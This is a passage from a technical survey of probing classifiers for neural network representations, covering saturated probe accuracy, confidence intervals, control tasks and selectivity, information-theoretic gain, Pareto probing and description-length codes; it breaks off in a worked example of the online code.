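# Alternatives to saturated probe accuracy: selectivity, description length, usable information, margin and calibration

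## What a probe measures and why its accuracy stops being informative

Researchers use probing to find out what information a trained neural network carries in its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. They feed the network inputs with a known property, such as a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true, and record the activations at one layer. They then train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from those activations. If the probe does well on new inputs, the property is recoverable from that layer. The method took shape around 2015 and 2016 in work on word embeddings, translation systems and image classifiers, and it is still a standard tool for studying what language models represent.

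Probes are usually scored by accuracy. For many properties, probes on a modern model reach 95 to 100% accuracy at nearly every layer, so accuracy no longer distinguishes one layer, model or training checkpoint from another. Researchers have proposed measuring other quantities instead: how accurately the probe predicts meaningless labels, how many bits or training examples it needs, how far examples lie from its decision boundary, how much noise it tolerates, and how closely its confidence matches its accuracy.

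### How a probe works

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes probing with two functions. The original model f maps an input x to an output, and its activation vector at layer l, f_l(x), is the representation. The probe g predicts a property z from that vector. Training on labelled examples updates only g, while the weights of f stay frozen.

A common example is part-of-speech tagging on ELMo, a 2018 language model that represents each word in a sentence as 1,024 numbers at each layer. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on roughly 950,000 words of the Penn Treebank, a corpus that labels each word with one of 45 tags. Their linear probe computes softmax(Ah + b), where h is the word's representation, A is a matrix with one row per tag, and b is a vector of offsets. Ah + b therefore holds one score per tag, and softmax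 turns the 45 scores into probabilities that sum to one. Their probe with one hidden layer computes softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h)), where W₁h has 1,000 entries and ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero. The linear probe has about 46,000 weights to fit, while the probe with a hidden layer has more than a million.

To probe for a property of a whole sentence, the researcher also has to combine its word vectors into one. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) averages the vectors and fits one linear probe per layer. For 16 layers at each of 37 training checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 1B, this requires 592 probes for a single property.

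The score comes from examples held out of training. The split needs some care because near-duplicates on both sides would let a probe do well by recall. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, probed a code model for Python constructs such as the for loop. The prompts for each construct came from eight basic forms, and Wilam held out whole forms at a time.

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples for which the probe gives the correct label the highest probability. A correct answer at 51% confidence therefore counts the same as one at 99.9%. Accuracy also depends on the probe, the probing data, the model and the model's own training data, so we can't tell whether a score of 87.8, Belinkov's example, is high or low without something to compare it with.

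### Log loss, entropy and mutual information

Log loss uses the part of the probe's output that accuracy discards. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, taken over the held-out examples. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. If the correct labels of four examples got probabilities of 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, the losses are 0, 1, 1 and 2 bits, and the log loss is 1 bit. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and the same log loss is 0.693 nats.

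Two probes that choose between two labels can both be 100% accurate but have very different log losses. A probe that always gives the right label a probability of 60% has a log loss of 0.74 bits, while one that always gives it 99% has a log loss of 0.0145 bits.

The entropy of the labels, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), is the log loss of a predictor that ignores the representation and always outputs the label frequencies. It is 1 bit for two equally common labels and 0.47 bits for a 90/10 split, where the labels are more predictable. A probe with a log loss of 0.45 bits therefore improves on this predictor by 0.55 bits on the balanced task but by only 0.02 bits on the 90/10 task.

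Mutual information is how much the representation lowers the label's entropy: I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once h is known. For example, if the labels are balanced and the representation is a single yes-or-no value that agrees with the label 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

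Nobody can compute H(Z | h) directly for real activations, which have thousands of dimensions, but the label entropy minus a trained probe's log loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, note that the bound becomes tight only for a sufficiently expressive probe with unlimited data. They also note that computation on the input cannot add information about the label, so the raw text always scores at least as high on mutual information as any layer of the network that processes it.

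### Three kinds of ceiling

Probes sometimes score almost as high on an untrained network as on a trained one. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) used random weights in every ELMo layer above the word embeddings, and tagging accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%. This is probably because a random layer changes how a word's identity is encoded but doesn't erase it, and the word alone usually determines the tag.

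A classifier trained on the input text can expose the same problem without using the network. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) compared such classifiers with published probes that read a chatbot user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations. Classifiers using counts of short word sequences in the conversations reached 92 to 98% accuracy, against 94 to 98% for the probes. The conversations were role-played to reveal the attribute, so the high scores are not evidence for or against the claim that the model represents the user internally.

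Random baselines are not always high, though. *Inside the Loop* (2026), a study of transformers that follow chains of links through a permutation, reports that probes on an untrained model score within 0.008 of chance. The answer in that task depends on several tokens in combination and can't be determined from any single one. The choice of test items also matters. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (2023) reports that trained encoders regain a significant lead over random ones in almost all cases on filtered versions of the standard datasets.

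Accuracy can also saturate because of the probe's capacity, since a probe with enough of it may learn meaningless labels nearly as well as real ones. Hewitt and Liang assigned each distinct word a random tag, and their probe with one hidden layer reached 92.8% accuracy on these tags, compared with 97.3% on the true tags. If a representation preserves its whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

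Saturated accuracy hampers current work most when it occurs within a single trained model, where every layer or checkpoint scores about the same. In OLMo-2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson's probe for moral wording averages about 95% across layers by training step 4,000 and stays there through step 36,000. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports a similar plateau across the layers of ResNet152, an image classifier. Accuracy at telling animals from objects levels off around layer 124, so it no longer distinguishes the later layers.

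Scores based on ranking do not help either. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) probes a model of Sudoku-like grids, and one family of its probes has an AUC of about 1.0 from layer 4 through the last layer.

Removing one of these ceilings does not necessarily remove the others. Wilam's probes easily pass both baseline checks, with 50% accuracy (chance) on shuffled labels and a median of 65.3% on the untrained network. The probes therefore clearly detect something the network learned in training. But their median accuracy is 99.8% after 4 billion training tokens and 99.9% after 2 trillion, so it cannot be used to rank the checkpoints.

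### What a finite test set can resolve

A probe that makes no errors on 300 held-out examples could still have a true error rate of about 1%, since a probe with that rate would make no errors on 300 examples about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In general, if a probe makes no errors on n examples, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true error rate is about 3/n.

The error bar that most papers print hides this. It is a multiple of the standard error √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the measured accuracy, and at a = 1 it has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that such intervals are unreliable on small test sets in general: in their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson score interval or a Bayesian one. For a test set of 300, the usual formula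 and the Wilson formula give these 95% intervals:

| Correct out of 300 | Accuracy | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 98.7% to 100% |
| 299 | 99.7% | 99.0% to 100.3% | 98.1% to 99.9% |
| 297 | 99.0% | 97.9% to 100.1% | 97.1% to 99.7% |
| 294 | 98.0% | 96.4% to 99.6% | 95.7% to 99.1% |

All four Wilson intervals overlap. Testing two probes on the same examples makes the comparison more precise, because the difference in accuracy depends only on the examples where they disagree. But even if one probe makes no errors, the other must make at least six for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in an exact two-sided sign test, which on 300 examples means 98% accuracy against 100%.

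Distinguishing two probes by accuracy takes many more test examples when both are close to 100%. If the probes are tested on separate sets, halving the error rate from 20% to 10% is a difference of 1.96 standard errors with about 100 examples per probe. Halving it from 0.2% to 0.1% takes about 11,500 examples per probe to reach the same threshold. A researcher who scans many layers will also find one that scores best even if the layers are equally accurate. If 24 layers all had a true accuracy of 99% and made their errors independently, their measured accuracies on 300 test examples would typically range from about 98% to 100%.

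Real test sets often provide less evidence than the same number of independent examples would, because prompts built from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. Splitting a test set into categories reduces the evidence for each comparison further. Reblitz-Richardson tests each moral category on 16 examples, so scores of 100% and 87.5% differ by only two examples, and rightly does not infer an ordering from that difference.

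A very large test set removes most of the sampling error but not the variation from training the probe. Voita and Titov tested their probes on 56,684 words, and the ranking of ELMo's first and second layers still changed with the random seed. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48% for the first layer and 97.31% for the second. With another, it was 97.38% for the first and 97.48% for the second.

### What a replacement has to do

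A better measure should separate cases already known to differ, such as trained and untrained networks, or real and random labels. These cases can test a measure because the right answer is known, whereas nobody knows in advance which of ELMo's two upper layers represents parts of speech better. Plausible measures can fail this test. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many rarely active features, to trained and untrained networks. The features' automatic interpretability scores largely overlapped between the two.

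The ranking should also hold when the probe's settings change, such as its hidden size, random seed or amount of training data. On ELMo's embedding layer, accuracy was higher for random labels than for real ones in eight of the ten probe settings that Voita and Titov tried, and higher for real labels in only two. Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, accordingly advise running each comparison over a range of probe complexities and trusting it more if the trend holds throughout.

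Finally, the measure should respond to the property and not to something that varies alongside it, such as the difficulty of the data. Garg trained transformers to pool the results of simulated studies and then moved them to noisier data. The share of variance that a probe could predict in one target quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. This drop does not show that the representation was damaged, because the best possible prediction from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered about as much of the available range as before.

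Activation scale, the typical size of a layer's activations, is a nuisance factor for any measure expressed in the activations' own units. Such a measure can change without discriminating between representations. Log loss can also change when the representation doesn't. If a linear probe gives the right label a probability of 88%, doubling all its weights and its offset raises that to 98% and cuts the loss from 0.18 to 0.03 bits, even though the representation and every predicted label stay the same.

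Repeating a measurement helps show whether a change between checkpoints is more than noise. Wilam draws every set of prompts twice and divides each change by the difference between the two draws, counting a ratio below one as noise. This guards against chance but not against a systematic confound. Reblitz-Richardson tracked critical noise, the amount of random noise that brings a probe's accuracy below a threshold, while accuracy stayed flat. For a probe on sentences whose moral sense depends on context, critical noise fell from 4.65 to 2.46 between steps 7,000 and 30,000. The fall passed a preregistered check across four data splits, but it disappeared when each layer's activations were rescaled to the same size.

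## Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can reach high accuracy by learning a property from its training labels, even when the model does not represent that property. Hewitt (2019), in the blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, gives a toy example with three parts of speech, Q, R and S. The model's representation contains a symbol that separates Q from the other two but is the same for R and S. If the representation also shows which word it came from, the probe can memorise which words are R and which are S. It then separates all three classes, although the model distinguishes only two.

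Hewitt and Liang estimate how much a probe can achieve through memorisation by training it on a control task, in which the labels are random and can only be memorised. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

### Building the control task

For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang randomly assign each distinct word in the corpus one of the 45 tags, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs. They pick common tags more often, so the random labels have roughly the same frequencies as the real ones. In their example, counting punctuation marks as words, "The cat ran quickly." has the control labels 10, 37, 10, 15 and 3, and "The dog ran after!" has 10, 15, 10, 42 and 42. "The" and "ran" both happened to get tag 10, so they have it in both sentences.

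They then train a new probe, with the same design and settings, to predict the random tags from the same activations, and score it on held-out sentences. The tags did not exist when the model was trained, so the probe can learn them only by identifying each word from its vector and memorising that word's tag. A probe that did this perfectly would be right on every held-out word that also occurs in its training data and at chance on the rest.

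These are the results for ELMo's first layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, dropout 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

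Accuracy on the real tags varies by only half a point across the six probes, while selectivity ranges from 4.1 to 33.0. The standard probe with a hidden layer beats the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones, so its small advantage on the real tags could easily come from memorisation.

Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for dependency edge prediction, in which a probe has to identify the word that each word in a sentence attaches to grammatically. The control task randomly assigns each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single matrix, reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% and 93.0%, for a selectivity of −0.7. The negative value means only that the probe was more accurate on the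 control task. The bilinear probe is more selective but less accurate on the real task, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher may prefer the probe with a hidden layer, because a bilinear probe seems unable to extract some of the syntactic information.

### Which limits on the probe raise selectivity

Shrinking the probe worked best for tagging. With ten hidden units instead of 1,000, the probe lost 0.1 points of accuracy and gained 12.1 points of selectivity. Ten units are probably enough to separate 45 real tags but too few to memorize arbitrary tags for thousands of words.

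Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, also helped at the right strength. On dependency edges, it raised the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2, while accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.5%. But none of the limits worked over a broad range of settings, so a researcher has to search for a good setting.

Training on 4,000 or 400 sentences instead of 39,832 raised selectivity on tagging. Hewitt and Liang take this as a sign that the real task needs fewer examples than the control. But part of the gain is automatic, because with fewer training sentences, more of the held-out words are new to the probe, and no probe can predict a random tag for a word it has never seen. On dependency edges, the smaller training sets also substantially reduced accuracy on the real task.

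Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most common way of restraining probes at the time. It made linear and bilinear probes more selective, but did not consistently do the same for probes with hidden layers. Stopping training early had little effect on tagging but helped the hidden-layer probes on dependency edges. Both methods are meant to reduce the gap between training and test accuracy. A probe that has memorised a tag for each word has no such gap on familiar words, because the same tags are also correct in new sentences.

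Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of ten linear probes and ten probes with a hidden layer. The probes with a hidden layer were better at telling adjectives from nouns, as in "rental equipment", but they often tagged singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Dataproducts", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that these probes detect the -s ending and the proper noun separately and combine the two themselves. If so, their output is a worse guide to the model's own categories.

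### What selectivity measures at the ceiling

Selectivity can also compare representations, with the probe's design held constant. If a is real accuracy and c is control accuracy, the selectivities S of two layers differ by

S₂ − S₁ = (a₂ − a₁) − (c₂ − c₁).

When real accuracy has saturated, the first bracket is close to zero, and selectivity simply ranks the layers by control accuracy, with the lowest first. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two upper layers with an untrained network that reads the same word embeddings. Subtracting selectivity from real accuracy gives the control accuracies:

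| Probe | Representation | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| One hidden layer | Untrained network | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo, second layer | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

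With the linear probe, accuracy is 0.6 points lower on the second layer than on the first, but selectivity is 5.4 points higher. The whole increase comes from the control task, where accuracy is 6.0 points lower.

Selectivity correctly ranks the untrained network lowest for both probes, even though the hidden-layer probe is slightly more accurate there than on ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the second layer cannot rely as much on word identity and must be using something the model learned. That is plausible, but a control accuracy of 88.2% means that the hidden-layer probe can still identify most words in that layer well enough to recall an arbitrary tag.

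The larger difficulty is that control accuracy depends on how easily the probe can read word identity, not on how well the layer encodes parts of speech. If a layer made words within each part of speech harder to tell apart and changed nothing else, its selectivity would rise even though its encoding of parts of speech stayed the same. Hewitt notes that the result fits the explanation that probes do better on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there, but doesn't confirm it. The result only reopens the question of which layer represents parts of speech better. Voita and Titov later scored the same control tasks in bits instead of accuracy.

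### Shuffled labels on a yes/no task

Many probes sort whole inputs into two classes, such as true and false statements. Statements rarely repeat, so they have no obvious counterpart to a word that keeps the same random tag each time it appears. Researchers often shuffle the labels across examples instead. Probe-Ably, a probing toolkit by Ferreira and colleagues, assigns random labels to individual examples unless the user supplies a control task.

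On a balanced task, this kind of control gives no information beyond accuracy. The held-out control labels are coin flips independent of the training labels, so every probe scores 50% on them on average, however much it has memorised. Selectivity is then accuracy minus 50 points at every layer. Layers with accuracies of 99.0% and 99.8% have selectivities of 49.0 and 49.8 points, so their ranking and the gap between them don't change.

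Subtracting control accuracy can make the comparison between layers less reliable. On 300 held-out examples, control accuracy has a standard error of 2.9 points, so chance variation in the control can be larger than a 0.8-point difference between layers. Shuffled labels can still help catch mistakes, since a control score well above 50% could mean that the researcher tested the probe on its own training examples.

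A control task is informative only if something in the inputs recurs across the training and test sets. If a dataset contains several statements about each of many cities, for example, a researcher could give each city a random label and test the probe on new statements about the same cities. This conflicts with the common precaution of holding out whole groups of related examples, as Wilam did with the basic forms of the code prompts. The random labels of held-out groups can't be learned from the training set, so control accuracy returns to chance.

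### The case for using the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. They treat probing as estimating mutual information, and a probe's log loss gives only a lower bound on it. The shortfall is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true label probabilities and the probe's, so a probe with a lower expected loss always gives a tighter estimate. On this view, there is no difference between finding linguistic structure in a representation and learning the task from it.

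Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. Real words can be ambiguous, as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives every word exactly one tag. The best solution is therefore a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training, or the most common tag for a new word. Maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, and they question why that is a virtue, since much of knowing a language is having memorised facts about its words. They also interpret the "Dataproducts" errors differently, arguing that the simpler probes are more likely to mislead because the probes with hidden layers make fewer errors overall.

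The argument holds if the goal is to estimate mutual information. It is of little use for comparing layers, because an ideal probe would recover the same amount of information from every layer that preserves the input. Pimentel and colleagues recognise this and conclude that the field needs a rigorous definition of how easily information can be extracted, but they do not attempt one.

In place of control tasks they propose control functions, which change the representation and leave the labels alone. A control function c maps each contextual vector to a vector that depends only on the word. This can be a fastText embedding, which is the same in every sentence, or a one-hot vector, which has a separate coordinate for each word. The gain is the extra information in the original representation:

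gain = I(Z; h) − I(Z; c(h)) = H(Z | c(h)) − H(Z | h).

To estimate it, they train one set of probes on the contextual vectors and another on the word-level vectors, then take the difference between their held-out log losses. For each estimate, they train 50 networks with random settings and keep the one with the lowest validation loss.

They applied this to multilingual BERT, a language model from 2018, in eleven languages. For English part-of-speech tags, whose entropy is 3.61 bits, the log loss was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, a gain of 0.16 bits. In Turkish, the loss was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, a gain of −0.13. The gain was positive in five of the eleven languages. For dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, the gain was positive in all eleven. It was largest in English, at 0.55 bits, or 12% of the label entropy.

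A true gain cannot be negative, since computation cannot add information. The estimates were negative because the probes had limited data and fitted BERT's vectors less well than fastText's. So even the strongest available probes partly measured how easy the vectors were to learn from.

When probe accuracy is saturated, the gain has a weakness similar to that of shuffled labels. The word-level vectors are the same for every layer, so their log loss is constant. Subtracting a layer's log loss from this constant shows how much the layer improves on the word-level baseline, but it ranks the layers exactly as log loss alone would.

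### How nearly equivalent the two criteria are

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that selectivity and gain are almost equivalent if both use log loss. They first defend the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues reject. A probe's log loss is H(Z) − I(Z; h) + KL, where KL is the divergence described above. A low loss alone therefore does not show whether the representation is informative or the probe fits well.

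Let Z′ be the control label and KL′ the divergence of the control probe. Subtracting the real loss from the control loss gives

I(Z; h) − I(Z′; h) + [H(Z′) − H(Z)] + (KL′ − KL).

The square bracket contains only label entropies, which are the same for every probe. If the control labels are independent of the representation, I(Z′; h) is zero. If the probe also fits both tasks equally well, the last bracket is zero, leaving the mutual information plus a constant. The same steps work for the gain if the control function produces random vectors that contain no information about the labels.

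The independence assumption fails for Hewitt and Liang's control task because the labels depend on the word, and the representation largely reveals the word. This is why probes can reach 71% or 93% accuracy on random tags. If a layer preserves the input completely, I(Z′; h) equals the entropy of the control labels, so the control loss is just KL′. The true uncertainty H(Z | h) is also the same for all such layers, so any difference in selectivity between them must come from KL and KL′. Zhu and Rudzicz treat these terms as estimation error, but they are what a researcher wants to measure when asking how easily a probe can use each layer.

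Zhu and Rudzicz's experiment gives only weak support for the equivalence. They trained probes for part-of-speech tagging on multilingual BERT in English, French and Spanish, with more than 10,000 combinations of settings, and computed Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and equal 1 when the rankings are identical. The correlations between selectivity in accuracy and gain in log loss were close to zero, at 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14 in the three languages. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because it matches the correlation between the accuracy and log-loss versions of a single criterion. But that correlation is also close to zero, ranging from 0.06 to 0.18, so switching between accuracy and log loss changes the ranking of the probes almost completely. The derivation concerns selectivity and gain when both are measured in log loss, and they don't report a correlation for that pair.

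Both criteria generally favoured small probes, a little weight decay and at least 24,000 training steps. However, a single hidden layer of 40 to 80 units often did better than the very smallest probes.

### Plotting accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) take a position between the two sides. Three of them also worked on the case for the strongest probe. They argue that measuring only accuracy reveals more about the sentence than about the representation. A one-hot vector would be the best representation if only simplicity counted, because it provides the word's identity and a very simple probe can use little else. They therefore train many probes of different complexity on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity. The probes that no other probe beats on both counts form the Pareto frontier. The area under this frontier, up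 to a fixed maximum complexity, is the Pareto hypervolume. They advise against publishing the hypervolume without the curve.

One of their complexity measures for linear probes is the nuclear norm, the sum of the weight matrix's singular values, which they penalise with varying strength during training. Another is the matrix's rank. For probes with hidden layers, they shuffle the labels over individual words in the text and measure how well the probe fits them. Unlike in a control task, the same word can have different random labels in different places, and accuracy is measured on the training data. Shuffled labels are informative because a probe with more capacity can memorise more of its training examples, even though all probes would perform at chance on new ones.

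Part-of-speech tagging remained a poor test even with this method. When complexity was measured by the nuclear norm, both fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. When it was measured by memorisation, simple probes did as well as complex ones, so there was little trade-off between accuracy and complexity. A dictionary that returns a label for each word from the training data scores 86% on English tags.

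Pimentel and colleagues found a clear separation between representations only when they switched to full dependency parsing, where the probe predicts the grammatical head of every word. In English, the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but was slightly behind fastText in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27). When accuracy is saturated at every level of complexity, the frontiers are flat and equally high, so the hypervolume is saturated too.

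### Selectivity in larger language models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, applied control tasks to 25 models, from BERT to models with 8 billion parameters, and to six languages. They probed for a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share. For the control, they gave each distinct word form a random class. They compared a linear probe with one that has a hidden layer of 64 units.

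For English inflection, the linear probe gave these results in BERT-Base and Llama 3.1 8B. The control accuracies again come from subtraction.

| Depth in the network | BERT: real | BERT: control | BERT: selectivity | Llama: real | Llama: control | Llama: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.4 | 58.6 | 34.8 | 91.2 | 87.1 | 4.1 |
| 25% | 97.1 | 48.5 | 48.6 | 97.1 | 45.5 | 51.6 |
| 50% | 97.7 | 42.1 | 55.6 | 97.4 | 49.2 | 48.2 |
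| 75% | 96.6 | 37.0 | 59.6 | 97.6 | 50.2 | 47.4 |
| 100% | 95.1 | 34.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 46.5 | 49.7 |

Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through Llama, accuracy rises by only 0.5 points, while selectivity falls by 4.2. In BERT, accuracy peaks in the middle and selectivity at the end. Most of the change in selectivity comes from control-task accuracy, as in ELMo. These results show that word forms become harder to read with depth in BERT, but not that its last layer encodes inflection best. Accuracy at that layer is 2.6 points lower than in the middle.

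Li and Subramani found a similar pattern across training checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. Inflection accuracy was high from the earliest checkpoints they tested and improved only slightly afterwards. Selectivity rose quickly over the first few checkpoints and then levelled off. Selectivity therefore separates some early checkpoints that accuracy does not, mainly because random labels become harder to learn, but it is of little use later in training.

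The probe with a hidden layer was usually less selective than the linear one. Halfway through BERT-Base, its inflection accuracy was 98.3%, compared with 97.7% for the linear probe, but its selectivity was 41.6, compared with 55.6. Li and Subramani conclude that the extra capacity is mostly used to fit spurious correlations, which is consistent with the ELMo results.

Some exceptions show how selectivity can mislead. A probe that trains badly can look selective because it also fails on the control task. Halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, the hidden-layer probe had slightly lower accuracy than the linear probe on English inflection but higher selectivity, 64.7 against 58.9, because it learned fewer of the random labels. Poor training is a likely reason, since at the model's first layer the same kind of probe reached only 66.6% on the real task, compared with 91.3% for the linear probe.

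The clearest case is the Turkish lexeme task. In a small model trained only on Turkish, at a quarter of its depth, the linear probe had 97.3% accuracy and a selectivity of 0.8, while the hidden-layer probe had 53.6% accuracy and a selectivity of 18.5. A probe that is wrong on almost half the words is weak evidence that a non-linear probe can extract additional signal, which is how Li and Subramani interpret the higher selectivity in Turkish.

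The lexeme results also support Pimentel and colleagues' objection about memorisation. Lexeme selectivity was low in most models, and Li and Subramani infer that the high accuracy in early layers comes mostly from surface correlations. But a word's form nearly determines its lexeme, so the real task also consists largely of memorising a label for each form. In their Chinese data, 11,237 word forms belong to 11,184 lexemes, so the real labels correspond almost one-to-one with the word forms and are about as arbitrary as the control labels. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the linear probe's accuracy on Chinese lexemes ranged from 67% to 91% over the five depths reported, while its selectivity stayed within 0.3 points of zero.

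## Description length

Voita and Titov measure codelength instead of comparing accuracy with a control task. Codelength is the number of bits needed to send the real labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits needed for the probe. It is short if a simple probe predicts the labels well, or if a probe learns to predict them from few examples. Two layers with the same final accuracy can therefore have different codelengths.

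The idea comes from the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. The principle holds that the best explanation of a dataset is the one that gives the shortest description of it (Grünwald and Roos, *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, 2019).

### Sending labels with a probe

Voita and Titov describe a game between a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have the representations h₁ to hₙ, but only Alice has the labels y₁ to yₙ. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Suppose for now that both also have the same trained probe. Alice can then use short codewords for labels with a high predicted probability and long ones for the rest. In the best possible code, a label with predicted probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so all the labels together cost

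L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ),

to within one bit for the whole message. This is the log loss in bits times the number of labels. Nobody actually builds the code, since only its theoretical length matters.

Without a probe, Alice can treat all K classes as equally likely and use log₂ K bits for each label. For n labels, the total is n log₂ K bits, called the uniform codelength. It is about 5.2 million bits for the 950,028 words and 45 tags of the Penn Treebank experiments. Compression is the uniform codelength divided by a code's codelength, so a compression of 10 means the code needs a tenth as many bits as the uniform code. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018), which describes both of the codes that Voita and Titov use, inverts this ratio, so lower values are better in its results.

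Uneven label frequencies inflate compression. With a 90/10 split between two labels, the frequencies alone give a compression of 2.1. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) avoids this by comparing codelengths with the label entropy.

The mutual information between label and representation is an upper limit on the average number of bits per label that a code can save relative to the label entropy. Layers with the same mutual information can still differ in how many bits it takes to give Bob a good probe.

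Bob cannot train the probe himself because he has no labels, and sending him the weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers would take far too many bits. Voita and Titov's default probe has two hidden layers of 1,000 units and about 2.07 million weights. Sending these weights would take 66 million bits, nearly 13 times as many as sending the tags with no probe.

### The variational code

The variational code uses fewer bits by sending each weight only as precisely as the predictions require. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior, a probability distribution α over the probe's weights. If Alice rounds each of the m weights in θ to a precision ε, sending them takes about −log₂(α(θ)εᵐ) bits.

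Many nearby settings of the weights predict the labels about equally well, so Alice fits a distribution β over the weights and picks one θ from it. She can let some other data that she also wants to send determine which θ she picks. Once Bob has decoded the labels, he can repeat Alice's training to find β and recover the other data from her choice. The choice carries −log₂(β(θ)εᵐ) bits of this data, which count as a refund. Subtracting the refund cancels ε, and the average cost of the weights is

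E[log₂ β(θ) − log₂ α(θ)] = KL(β ‖ α),

where the average is over θ drawn from β. Adding the cost of the labels gives the variational codelength:

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ)].

Training adjusts β to minimise this sum. Suppose a single weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If β leaves the weight at its prior, the weight adds nothing to the description length. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 3.3 bits, and reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 raises this to 6.6 bits. The extra precision reduces the sum only if it shortens the code for the labels by more than 3.3 bits.

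Voita and Titov use a prior that favours weights near zero, so training removes whole units from the probe. The size of the remaining probe is a second indication of how complex the task is.

The variational code is never shorter than the Bayesian codelength, −log₂ ∫ p_θ(y | h) α(θ) dθ, where the integral averages the probability of the labels over the prior α on the weights. The excess is the KL divergence between β and the exact posterior, the distribution over weights that follows from the prior and the labels. A variational code can therefore be long because the labels are hard to predict from the representation, or only because β approximates the posterior poorly.

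### The online code

In the online code, also called the prequential code, Alice never sends the weights. She and Bob agree on the probe's design, its training procedure and a random seed, so that both get the same probe from the same labels. They also divide the n labels into blocks ending at t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S = n. Alice sends the first block with the uniform code. Both then train a probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the second. They train a new probe on the first two blocks to encode the third, and continue to the end. If θᵢ denotes the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, the codelength is

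L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations),

with i running from 1 to S − 1. Apart from the first block, every label serves once as test data before it becomes training data.

For example, take 1,600 binary labels with blocks ending at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. A probe learns quickly from layer A and slowly from layer B:

| Labels | A: bits per label | A: total bits | B: bits per label | B: total bits |
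|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
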